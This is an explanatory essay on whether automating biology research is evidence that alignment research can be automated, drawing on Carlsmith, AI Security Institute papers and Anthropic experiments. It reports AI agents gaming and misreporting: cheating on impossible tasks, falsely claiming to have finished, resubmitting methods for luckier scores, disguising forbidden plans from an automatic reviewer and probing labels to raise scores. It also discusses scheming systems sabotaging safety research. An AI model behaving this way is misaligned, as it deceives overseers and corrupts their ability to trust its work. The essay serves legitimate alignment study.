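The faults that would spoil automated alignment research also cost companies money in other fields. A drug company won't keep paying for an AI biologist that flatters its users or writes convincing but wrong proposals. Carlsmith therefore expects companies to work hard on evaluating fuzzy research, and their methods to carry over to alignment. He thinks that once AI systems can do sciences like biology, there will be reason for optimism about automating alignment research too.

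The comparison is reasonable because people judge a lot of alignment research the way they judge biology. In one of Carlsmith's examples, researchers trained models to write insecure code and found that the models became misaligned in other ways. Other researchers can repeat that experiment, suggest a different explanation and test it. They have an advantage over biologists, since they can inspect and change any part of a model and don't have to wait for cells to grow.

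Alignment is a young field, though, with few experts and far fewer examples of good research than biology, so a training method that worked in biology might not have enough data to work in alignment. The comparison also holds only if the AI system tries equally hard in both fields, and a scheming system could do excellent biology while sabotaging alignment research.

### What each route would hand over

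If a company built a good AI biologist by solving evaluation first, only some of what it developed along the way would help alignment researchers.

| Built for biology | Use in alignment research |
|---|---|
| Faster cell experiments and laboratory robots | Almost none |
| Rubrics for biological proposals | Experts would need to write new ones, but could reuse lessons about grading |
| Proxies that predict results in patients | None directly, and checking new proxies requires known outcomes |
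| Ways for AI systems to help people find errors | Probably considerable |

So whether success in biology should reassure us about automating alignment research depends on how companies solve biology's evaluation problem. If they do it mainly with better disease models, as Scannell's work on drug discovery implies they should, alignment researchers will gain little.

The methods most likely to carry over are those for *scalable oversight*, which use AI to help people judge difficult work. People might split a long argument into parts and check each one, or have two AI systems debate a claim in front of a human judge. Carlsmith doubts that these methods can make up for every gap in expertise. He thinks a large team of untrained online workers would struggle to judge new research in string theory, even if AI systems debated it for them. But the first automated alignment researchers would only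 have to match top human experts, and checking work at that level should be easier than checking work far beyond it.

A company that succeeded through skill transfer would have a capable system but no new way to judge its work. Suppose training on mathematics and code produced a system that often found the causes of diseases. Laboratories would confirm this over time. The same system could write a plan for controlling a much stronger AI, but its developers might not be able to tell whether the plan would work.

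Transfer to biology would still be some evidence about alignment, because a skill that had carried over from mathematics to one fuzzy field would be more likely to carry over to another. Carlsmith gives an example of physics problems at three levels of difficulty. Biology would correspond to level two, where people can still check the answers, and the hardest alignment research would correspond to level three. The inference is weaker if alignment differs from biology in kind as well as in difficulty.

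### Higher stakes and fewer experiments

Carlsmith qualifies his argument in several ways. He worries that success in biology might come too late or require more dangerous systems, and he points out that mistakes in alignment research could do much more harm. A company can retry a training run ruined by bad advice, but it might not get another chance after a mistake in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe to use.

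Suppose a developer's safety checks have a 5% chance of missing a catastrophic fault each time it releases a stronger system. Over ten releases, the chance of missing at least one is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A drug company could tolerate early tests that were wrong 5% of the time, because it would catch most of the mistakes in later trials.

Carlsmith thinks the most important limit is that some alignment research is conceptual. People are worst at judging this kind of research because no experiment or proof can settle whether it is right. Examples include deciding which dangers from future systems to plan for and criticising methods that nobody can test yet.

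He is cautiously optimistic that developers could build the first automated alignment researchers without major conceptual advances, just as they might build an AI physicist without doing much physics themselves. But he assumes that making a superintelligent system safe would eventually require a lot of conceptual work, which somebody would have to judge.

### Does biology already need conceptual skill?

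A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that ordinary science depends more on conceptual thinking than Carlsmith allows. The commenter had looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb the chemicals they use to signal to each other, and found that some sources gave about 1 millisecond and others about 10. The commenter believed that the shorter figure measured how long the chemical takes to drift out of the gap between the cells, and that whoever reported it had wrongly assumed that reabsorption clears the gap.

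Repeating the two experiments wouldn't reveal the error, because both would give the same results again. To find it, somebody has to suspect that an experiment doesn't measure what people think it measures. A scientist who trusted only measurements might instead decide that biology is messy and stop looking.

The critic concluded that training an AI system mainly on experimental results won't make it a good scientist unless it also happens to pick up conceptual skill. The critic also concluded that market pressure will push companies to develop that skill, since they will want good AI scientists.

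Carlsmith replied that research can need conceptual thinking without being conceptual in his sense. For example, if an AI system suggested that the 1-millisecond figure measured drift, biologists could probably test the idea. He agreed that companies would want AI systems that think well about concepts, but said this still leaves the alignment research that resembles philosophy, where people have no such test.

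The critic answered that people can usually check an idea once they have it, but can't check that nothing is missing. A scientist can look into an omission that an AI system points out in a paper, but learns little if the system reports that the paper is fine. Carlsmith, who was looking for reasons why alignment would be harder than other fields, thought that developers would face much the same problem elsewhere, for example when asking an AI system for a more efficient model design. The critic largely agreed, and added that if reinforcement learning doesn't teach conceptual skill, it won't produce very good scientists either, and developers may need systems quite unlike today's language models.

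The LabBench results support the critic's point about omissions, since GPT-6 Astra did much better once a person pointed out what it had overlooked. Companies that want AI biologists have a clear reason to fix this weakness, and fixing it could also help with alignment research.

But a skill can exist without anyone being able to prove it. Another reader pointed out that in biology, people with good judgement often work out the answer early from indirect hints, and later experiments force everyone else to agree. Philosophy has no comparable experiments, so bad ideas can survive, and the people who hold them can hire others who agree. An AI system might therefore be right about a conceptual question in alignment and still fail to convince the people who have to decide.

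### Errors that reviewers miss

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that AI systems could produce misleading safety research even if they aren't scheming. They are concerned with tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. If people train an AI system on their own judgements of such tasks, the system will learn their mistakes, and the same people are unlikely to notice those mistakes when they review its work.

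One such task is judging how much a safety test reveals about a powerful AI system. Developers can't safely put the system where it could do serious harm and see what happens, so they use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models.

Another is combining the evidence. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a system is scheming. Ten studies then give reassuring results, each twice as likely if the system isn't scheming as if it is. If the studies are independent, the odds against scheming become 2¹⁰ to 1, so the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. If all ten rely on the same assumption and would succeed or fail together, they count as only one study. The odds are then 2 to 1, and the chance of scheming is still 33%.

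Bowkis and colleagues expect these problems to be worse when AI systems do the research. Copies of one model have the same blind spots, so their papers are less independent than papers by different people. Training for human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested.

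They also doubt that transfer will solve the problem, and respond to Amodei's argument for it. Models write well, but people can judge writing fairly reliably and have trained models on those judgements, so good writing is poor evidence that skills transfer to tasks people judge badly. Developers could train a system on a related task they can score, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests. But if those tests don't measure honesty, the system may learn only to predict the results of flawed tests.

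So far, this is mostly a prediction. The paper cites cases where models misbehaved on difficult tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible programming tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples that it had finished. But people caught these cases, and the paper also says that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. People also make systematic mistakes when they do alignment research themselves.

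Even so, the argument shows why success in biology might be misleading. Scientists have believed wrong theories for long periods before experiments corrected them. In the nineteenth century, for example, they thought light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. An AI biologist could be useful even if its reviewers missed many errors, because laboratory experiments and clinical trials would find them. In alignment, an error might not become clear until it caused a catastrophe.

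### Tests that are too dangerous to run

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the same institute's alignment team, develops this last point. It describes a trade-off between how direct a test is and how safe it is. Testing a drug in a petri dish is safe but may be misleading. Giving it to a patient shows what it does, but the patient may die if it fails.

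When companies train AI systems to do profitable work, they can often get direct and fairly safe feedback. They could let a system trade with pretend money, then with real money, and eventually have it try to raise the value of a company. Each step is riskier, but a company can lose money and learn from it. Even the answer to a fuzzy question, such as whether an idea for improving AI is any good, eventually shows up in test scores. But nobody can safely learn from releasing a misaligned superintelligence, because it would be too late to correct its training after a catastrophe.

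Biology falls between these cases. The heart drugs tested in the CAST trial killed some patients, but the investigators could stop the trial, and cardiologists learned that their proxy was wrong. Superintelligence researchers can't run such a trial, so they can't directly measure how well their safety tests predict the outcome they care about.

This also weakens the argument from money. Drug companies want better proxies, but they can check those proxies against patient trials. They have much less reason to pay for methods that work when no such trial is possible.

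According to the note, a lot depends on whether lessons from today's systems will hold for much stronger ones. One reader replied that AI progress has been fast but continuous, with small gaps between models. If that lasts, researchers could test each method on a system only slightly weaker than the next one. Small steps would help less if one of them gave a system the ability to hide its aims, because its behaviour in tests would then be poor evidence of those aims.

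### Ten failures that researchers could measure

Anthropic has already automated some alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, reward hacking, inventing facts and giving in to a user's false beliefs.

For each kind, five Claude agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, wrote the code and shared their results. Each method could train the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents knew which three to five benchmarks would measure their success, but never saw the test questions. A separate program scored each trained model on each benchmark:

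share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score).

The program then combined the shares with a geometric mean, which is low if a method fails on any benchmark. If a method closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average would be 57%, but the geometric mean would be 40%. It also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

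Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the kind of misbehaviour. For all ten kinds, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents didn't know about. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly held in longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When the agents tried to improve their score on only one benchmark, the result didn't generalise.

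Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the ten kinds of misbehaviour. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. On deception, Claude's methods closed an average of 85% of the gap over several runs, while six human proposals averaged 20%.

That comparison makes the difference look larger than it was. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't test and improve it, while Claude's result was the best of about 150 attempts. Anthropic itself reports that Claude's best method for deception was only 20% better than the best human proposal. Even if the quality of human and AI ideas followed the same normal distribution, the best of 150 would beat the best of six by about 1.4 standard deviations on average. Chen and colleagues see the comparison as evidence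 that AI systems can cheaply supply many promising methods for people to refine, rather than as a direct contest.

Another Claude model checked 1,601 attempts for cheating and found it in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In 8, an agent had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the automatic reviewer. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result, but a system that tried harder to avoid detection might have escaped the check.

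In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it closed 65% of the gap using around 2,400 training examples, while the released version of Opus 4.8 had closed 72%. Sonnet had been optimising for this kind of audit, so the result doesn't show that the two versions of Opus 4.8 were almost equally safe in general.

These experiments test the part of alignment research that most resembles a measurable task. People chose which failures to study and made sure the benchmarks worked, and a program then checked whether each method had succeeded. Chen and colleagues chose the problems partly because success could be measured, and they warn that the results may not apply to open-ended research that is hard to judge. The study therefore doesn't answer either objection from the AI Security Institute. Its closest counterpart in biology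 is GPT-5's search for a cheaper protein recipe, where the goal and the measurement were also settled beforehand.

An earlier Anthropic project shows how much can depend on the measurement. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked Claude agents to find ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. A score of 0 meant that the strong model did no better than the weak one, and 1 meant that it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. But when the team tried one of the agents' best methods on a production model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

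The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. One agent worked out a correct label by changing a single answer and checking whether its score rose. Wen and colleagues conclude that designing good evaluations is becoming the main obstacle in alignment research, rather than having and testing ideas.

Progress may slow even on failures that people can measure. Chen and colleagues note that some failures may appear only when an AI system works for days, so researchers would need many long runs to study them. Alignment researchers would then lose some of their speed advantage over biologists. Other failures may be too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

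### Using biology to test the judges

Carlsmith hopes that AI systems that can do empirical alignment research will help people learn to judge conceptual alignment research. These systems could run many experiments on debate and other forms of scalable oversight. In one of his proposals, researchers would hide recent results in string theory from an AI system. Physicists from other fields, who can't judge such work well themselves, would then try to reach the same results with the system's help. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest testing people on questions outside their expertise that experts can already answer.

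Biology could supply many such questions. Suppose a laboratory has established that a gene causes a disease but hasn't published the result. Two AI systems could argue for different genes in front of a judge who doesn't know the field. If judges usually chose the right gene after a debate and did worse without one, alignment researchers would have some evidence that debate helps people judge work they don't understand. The test would work whichever route had produced the AI biologists.

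An experiment like this would be harder to set up for conceptual research, where fewer questions have agreed answers. Carlsmith suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and checking whether people can find them with an AI system's help. But the person planting a mistake already knows about it, so this would be a weak test of whether people can find errors that nobody has thought of.
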